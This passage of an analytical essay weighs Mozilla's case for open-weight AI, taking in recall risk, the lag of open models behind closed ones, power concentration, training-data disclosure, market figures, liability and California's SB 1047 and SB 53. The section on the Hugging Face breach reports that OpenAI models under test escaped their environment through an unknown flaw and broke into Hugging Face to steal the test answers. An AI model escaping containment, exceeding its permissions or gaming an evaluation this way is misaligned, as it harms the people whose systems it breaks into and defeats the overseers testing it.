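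### The critics and the problem of recall

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against open release before the US Senate in July 2023. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, quotes him as saying that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". According to Krikorian, the reasoning is that once the weights are public, nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access. Also in 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models might soon pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of releasing them openly. They accepted that openness had served most software well, but wanted developers to seek its benefits in other ways where the danger was too great.

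Together these points make a stronger objection than the claim that open models are dangerous in general. Nobody can withdraw an open model if it proves harmful, while developers who keep a model closed can still release it later if it proves harmless. When the possible harm is severe and the evidence is incomplete, that difference is a reason to wait. The objection applies only to models close to having a dangerous ability, which most open models are not.

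In August 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model, because anyone can download and retrain it. He expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but he declines to campaign for a ban. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, which leaves time to prepare, and he expects governments to act quickly after a first serious incident. He thinks AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should provide a warning before a catastrophic one. He concedes that AI may advance so fast that nobody attempts an attack between those two stages.

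Alexander's patience depends on the first incident being small. A ban passed afterwards would stop later releases, but the model behind the incident and every other model already published would stay in circulation. If one of those could cause much worse harm, the ban would come too late.

Krikorian replies to Amodei that a developer can revoke access only from its customers, because that power comes from its contract with them, and the attackers whom Amodei fears "were never customers". Several of the companies that publish the strongest open weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are largely beyond the reach of American law. Hugging Face's site already holds two million open models, and no single mechanism can turn them all off.

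This is a good argument against expecting too much from an American ban, and GLM-5.3 supports it, but it does not answer the objection to releasing a particular model. While a model stays closed, an attacker who wants to use it has to become a customer, break into an account or steal the weights, and the developer has some chance of stopping each of these. Once the developer publishes the weights, the attacker no longer has to do any of this. Krikorian's reply works when an equally capable open model already exists, because releasing another then adds little risk. In April 2026, when AISI first saw a model complete its simulated network attack, no open-weight model was known to match Mythos, and Anthropic's decision to withhold it kept a capability from attackers.

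### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company in which Mozilla's venture fund holds shares. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what it had done, and they first tried closed models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also meant they did not have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials it referred to, to an outside provider.

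Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had deliberately turned down some safeguards while testing the models' skill at cyberattacks. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

The breach strongly supports the claim that keeping weights private does not by itself make a model safe. OpenAI had not published either model, and nobody outside the company had misused them. The containment around the models failed, which fits Mozilla's view that safety depends on the whole system. The incident is also a clear example of open weights helping a defender who needed a capable model at once and could not get a closed one to do the work.

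It is still one case, and an unusual one. Hugging Face has the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, which many hospitals and town councils lack. Fuller access to closed models was another possible solution to its problem, and OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders such access to its models. Hugging Face writes that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed services. GLM-5.2, the model that helped, was also several months behind the best closed models, so its success is a reason to publish models of that kind but doesn't show whether a developer should have published Mythos.

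A single rescue also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

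### How much time withholding buys

If other developers will soon publish an equivalent model, withholding one only delays the spread of its abilities. The delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap in overall ability at four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

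The table applies three possible gaps to two abilities. The first is completing AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network, which Mythos first did in April 2026. The second is completing a similar attack on a better-protected network with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two closed OpenAI models had done this. Each date in the table is the month of the report plus the gap, not a forecast.

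| Assumed gap | Open equivalent of the April 2026 ability | Open equivalent of the December 2026 ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | April 2027 |
| 8 months | December 2026 | August 2027 |
| 12 months | April 2027 | December 2027 |

An average gap may not hold for a particular ability. AISI described the April advance as one of the largest it had seen, and warned that its estimate of the gap could not predict when open models would match it. Whether they have since done so depends on how reliable they need to be. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in July, three months after Mythos, but only once in ten attempts. That may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but an attacker with only one chance would need a more reliable model. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, and Fasano and colleagues judge that it too can build complete attacks on its own.

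A four-month gap gives defenders only a temporary head start, as would a twelve-month gap, but publishing the weights immediately would have given them none. How much the extra time helps depends on the defender. Firefox now ships updates every week and can repair a great deal in four months, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may not be ready even after twelve.

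## Does openness limit concentrated power and make developers accountable?

Surman's second argument is about who controls AI, and it would matter even if nobody misused a model. He claims that a few companies control the technology. If developers publish the parts of their systems, he argues, other people can build on those parts, which creates competition, and inspect them, which makes developers accountable for what they have made.

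### A few companies and one government

Mozilla says on its website that newcomers can hardly enter the AI market without large sums for computing power. Nobel and colleagues likewise find that a handful of firms dominate every layer of AI, from chips and training data to finished products. They add that people disagree about whether this is bad. Some argue that regulators can watch a few large firms more easily than many small ones, and that only very large firms can compete with rivals backed by the Chinese state.

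Surman thinks badly designed rules would make the concentration of power worse. In *AI Insight Forum*, his written submission to the US Senate, Surman (2023) warned that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". He still wanted binding rules that applied to open-source developers too. The worry is that a large company can absorb the cost of a licence, while a start-up or volunteer project may have to give up. How serious this is depends on who would need a licence. A scheme that covered only models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train would not apply to most start-ups, though it could deprive them of the large open models they build on.

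By 2026 Surman was also worried about governments. In June the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Later that month Surman wrote that the suspension of Mythos had raised concerns about one government's ability to cut off technology that others use. He proposed a coalition of "middle powers", countries such as Canada that have considerable resources but are not superpowers, to develop open-source AI as an alternative to both Silicon Valley and China's laboratories. He pointed to Canada's new AI strategy, which prioritises open source, and to the EU's plans to favour it in public purchasing.

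The suspension helps Surman's case because it shows how the critics' main objection, that nobody can recall published weights, can also be an advantage. This is dangerous when criminals have the weights but useful to a hospital that depends on them. A foreign government could have kept running a downloaded model whatever Washington decided.

But it would have needed a good enough model to download, and would need another when that one became outdated. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. A country that relies on these models can keep the copies it has, but it depends on Chinese companies to release new ones. Middle powers can also train their own. Mozilla cites a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model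 on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. But Surman gives no evidence that such a consortium could match Mythos, and it would still need advanced chips, whose export Washington can also restrict.

### The dispute over training data

Open components help outsiders inspect a system only if developers publish the right ones. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

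*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which the Open Source Initiative released in October 2024, divided the open-source movement because it accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the data. It justifies this by arguing that AI researchers can usually change a trained model without its original data.

Mozilla endorsed the definition. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* argued that developers often struggle to share full datasets, and that a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open work. Mozilla acknowledged that some people would disagree about training data, and said it was working with EleutherAI to make open datasets more common. Copyright is part of the difficulty. Nobel and colleagues point out that a developer who documents its data gives copyright holders a guide to suing it, while a closed developer can treat the same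 information as a trade secret.

Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American free-software charity, objected that the definition does not require enough disclosure for the public to repeat the process of building a system. In December 2024 the technologist Sam Johnston went further and accused Mozilla of betraying its own manifesto. Johnston (2024) argued in *A Forgotten Manifesto* that outsiders cannot verify whether a model is fair or secure without the training data, and that leaving the data out favours a few corporations.

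The Open Source Initiative's reply works for people who want to modify a model but much less well for people who want to study one, and the Initiative accepts that training data is important for study. Surman's claim about accountability depends on people being able to study models, so Johnston has the better argument here. The charge of betrayal is harder to support, since Mozilla explained its compromise openly and had practical reasons for it.

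The sixteen releases, however, failed even the lenient standard that Johnston thought too weak. This is a problem for Surman's argument, in a June 2026 article, that with open-source AI "anyone can look under the hood" and that this transparency can make AI accountable by design. He cited the fast-growing use of open models as evidence of momentum. But most of the popular ones publish their weights and keep their data private, so their success is weak evidence of momentum for the kind of openness that he credits with accountability.

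### Whether open models create competition

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West conclude in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. They accept that the most open systems allow some outside scrutiny and let people reuse and extend existing models. But building and running AI at scale also takes data, labour, software frameworks and a great deal of computing power, and large companies control much of these. They also conclude that companies often use talk of openness to strengthen their position.

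A start-up that downloads a free model may still rent the computers to run it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and pay them more as it becomes more successful. Nobel and colleagues describe a similar pattern in which a company gives away a model's weights and charges for the hosting and expertise customers need to use them.

In his Senate submission, Surman warned that many companies were using openness "as a facade" and linked to an earlier paper by the same three critics. He said open source accelerates competition, especially when governments pair it with strong competition rules, and he has also called for public computing capacity. He and the critics therefore agree that publishing models is not enough, but he is much more confident that it helps even without the other reforms.

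Market figures partly test whether openness limits concentrated power. When it launched its 2026 report, Mozilla said that open models now account for roughly a third of real-world AI work but only 4% of the revenue. According to Business Standard (2026), the "third" refers to text passing through OpenRouter. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but gives a share of 20%. The most careful study is Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives figures from a second service, Vercel. All of them measure use in tokens, the small units of text that models process.

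| Source | Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Mozilla | Mainly OpenRouter, report of 2026 | About a third | 4% |
| Constellation Research | Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |

Open models' small share of revenue is mostly a result of their low prices. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost about six times as much on average. If customers buy 20 units of text from open models at $1 each and 80 equal units from closed models at $6 each, open models earn $20 of the $500 spent, or 4%. Cheap alternatives are one of the main things competition should produce, so their small share of revenue doesn't show that open models have failed to compete.

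Open weights also keep prices down in a way that closed models cannot, because any company with enough computing power can sell access to a published model. Nagle and Yue observe that these sellers push one another's prices down. DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, but other companies could keep hosting the weights it had already released. Business Standard reports that Mozilla credits open models with much of the fall in the price of GPT-4-level performance, from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in three years. Better chips and more efficient models must also have contributed.

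But Nagle and Yue found that people kept using closed models even when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. They suggest that the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models may explain this, but they could not separate these reasons. Nagle says in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that companies build an ecosystem around a closed model and cannot easily move it. In Mozilla's own survey, 51% of developers had put an open model into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models.

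None of this gives a reliable picture of the whole market. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in Nagle and Yue's study, and its customers are unusually willing to switch models. The study leaves out chatbot subscriptions. It also leaves out models that people run on their own machines, and including those would raise the open share. Estimates differ even for OpenRouter. Surman cites a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that puts the open share at nearly 30% by mid-2025, while Nagle and Yue measured about 20% at that time.

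Control may be moving away from models. Krikorian argues that power now lies in the harness, the software around the model, and that large laboratories are keeping it under their own control. He compares their customers to farmers who bought tractors but found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. He advises developers to keep their stored data portable and a second model ready. His point supports part of the *Nature* critique, because a free model will not make it easy for customers to leave if their records and working habits are tied to one company's harness.

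### When openness fails

In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) explain why a release can meet every formal test of openness and still leave power as concentrated as before. They distinguish between what a developer publishes, what people can then do with it, and the effects that openness is supposed to have. They use the term "failures of openness" for cases where one of these does not lead to the next.

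In one hypothetical example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority community's dialect and publishes the weights, code and training data under licences that let anyone use and change them. The community may still gain little independence. Its members may not be able to afford the computing power to adapt the model, or may not know what "open source" allows them to do. Local institutions may adapt the model once but then lack the staff to maintain it without the original developer's help.

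Paris and Rismani borrow this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and institutions interact. Mozilla similarly says that a model's safety depends on the whole system around it. By the same reasoning, published weights cannot guarantee competition or accountability either. The example is invented, so it shows how openness can fail but not how often it does.

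Mozilla reports that a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. This complicates the claim that openness limits concentrated power, because those communities gained control of their technology partly by restricting how others could use their data. A fully open release would not have allowed those restrictions.

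### Inspection and liability

In their 2020 white paper, Ricks and Surman warned that transparency works only where there are ways to hold someone accountable. Outsiders who inspect a system may discover that it discriminates or gives dangerous advice, but to hold its developer liable they also need a law that assigns responsibility and a regulator or court that can enforce it.

In his Senate submission, Surman gave the example of a mental-health company that adapts a large laboratory's model into a chatbot. If the chatbot gives patients harmful advice, either business might be at fault. Surman wanted the law to spread liability across the supply chain according to where a harm began and who could best prevent it. The laboratory is usually better placed to reduce bias and false statements in the model, while the mental-health company has to deal with risks specific to its patients. He was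 therefore sceptical of proposals to regulate only the companies that deploy AI.

He argued that openness would help to trace such faults. It can also expose faults in closed models, he said, citing researchers who had used open models to develop a way of testing the safety filters of popular proprietary chatbots. He also asked lawmakers to treat open-source projects more leniently, since fear of lawsuits could paralyse small ones. He wrote that a non-profit research group is in a different position from a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy.

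Nobel and colleagues show that American law may already be lenient toward open releases. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, and a developer that has given up control of its model can argue that it did not cause the harm others did with it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous system may therefore carry less legal risk than any other form of openness. A developer that publishes its safety tests and operating records, by contrast, gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The law may thus encourage developers to release weights, which is the form of openness hardest to reverse, and discourage them from publishing the tests and records that are most useful for accountability.

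### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 was meant to make the developers of the largest models responsible for them. In August 2024 Surman told Hendrix, in *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla* (2024), that the bill's intent was good, and he welcomed its plan for a public computing service, CalCompute. But he called the bill "really speculative", saying it would make open-source developers, who are often a community or a small group of researchers, predict how people might use their models and be accountable for that use. He mentioned a recent amendment that exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting a model, but said Mozilla had not yet decided whether the changes were enough.

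The bill's supporters, led by its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it did not apply to small developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and adapted versions that cost more than $10 million. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, but not to foresee every use.

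That answers Surman's objection as he put it, but the bill could still have hurt small developers indirectly. The company that trained a very large open model would have remained responsible for cheap modifications by others. Nobel and colleagues conclude that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have met the bill's requirements, because they cannot enforce safeguards on copies they no longer control. These developers might have stopped publishing their models, which would have deprived start-ups of models they could not afford to train. A supporter of the bill could answer that a developer who cannot take reasonable care against mass casualties should not publish.

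Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

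SB 53 applies to both open and closed models and does not require a developer to control copies after release. It requires some of the disclosure Surman wants without requiring developers to publish weights. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own published plan, but the law does not make developers compensate people their models harm.

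### Interests on both sides

Google is Mozilla's main source of income, but it also sells closed AI models and is one of the companies whose power Mozilla wants to limit. Mozilla therefore has a financial reason both to stay on good terms with Google and to find other income. According to the critical blog Taggart Tech, Mozilla's strategy pairs AI that advances its manifesto with "diversifying revenue away from search". Its investments in open-source AI companies serve both aims.

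In July 2026, as American officials debated restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Mozilla signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Microsoft, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and other organisations. The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release it. The list of signatories grew from 25 names to 235 by August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Krikorian wrote that Mozilla signed because it believed in the letter's substance, although it did not always agree with the other signatories.

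The alliance is odd for Mozilla. Mozilla's founding story is about breaking Microsoft's hold on the browser market, and its president had called for a middle-power coalition less than a month before it signed a letter about American leadership. The signatories asked for wider access to computing power and warned against premature restrictions on open models. They did not ask for stronger enforcement of competition law, which could have affected several of them, although Surman had described such enforcement in 2023 as an important companion to open source.

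Commercial interests explain much of the support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they control, so cheap open models could reduce their profits. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. Surman's warning about licensing is a milder version of the same charge.

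In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and agreed that they strengthen competition for at least some uses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones. These tests would burden Anthropic too, though a rich company can bear the cost more easily than a poor one.

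Financial motives do not predict everyone's position, since Google and OpenAI signed the July letter even though both mainly sell closed models. They also don't show whether a position is right, because Nvidia would profit from open weights and Anthropic from restrictions regardless of whether open release makes AI safer or more dangerous. Other people can check the claims by comparing prices, looking for the missing training data or testing a model before its release.
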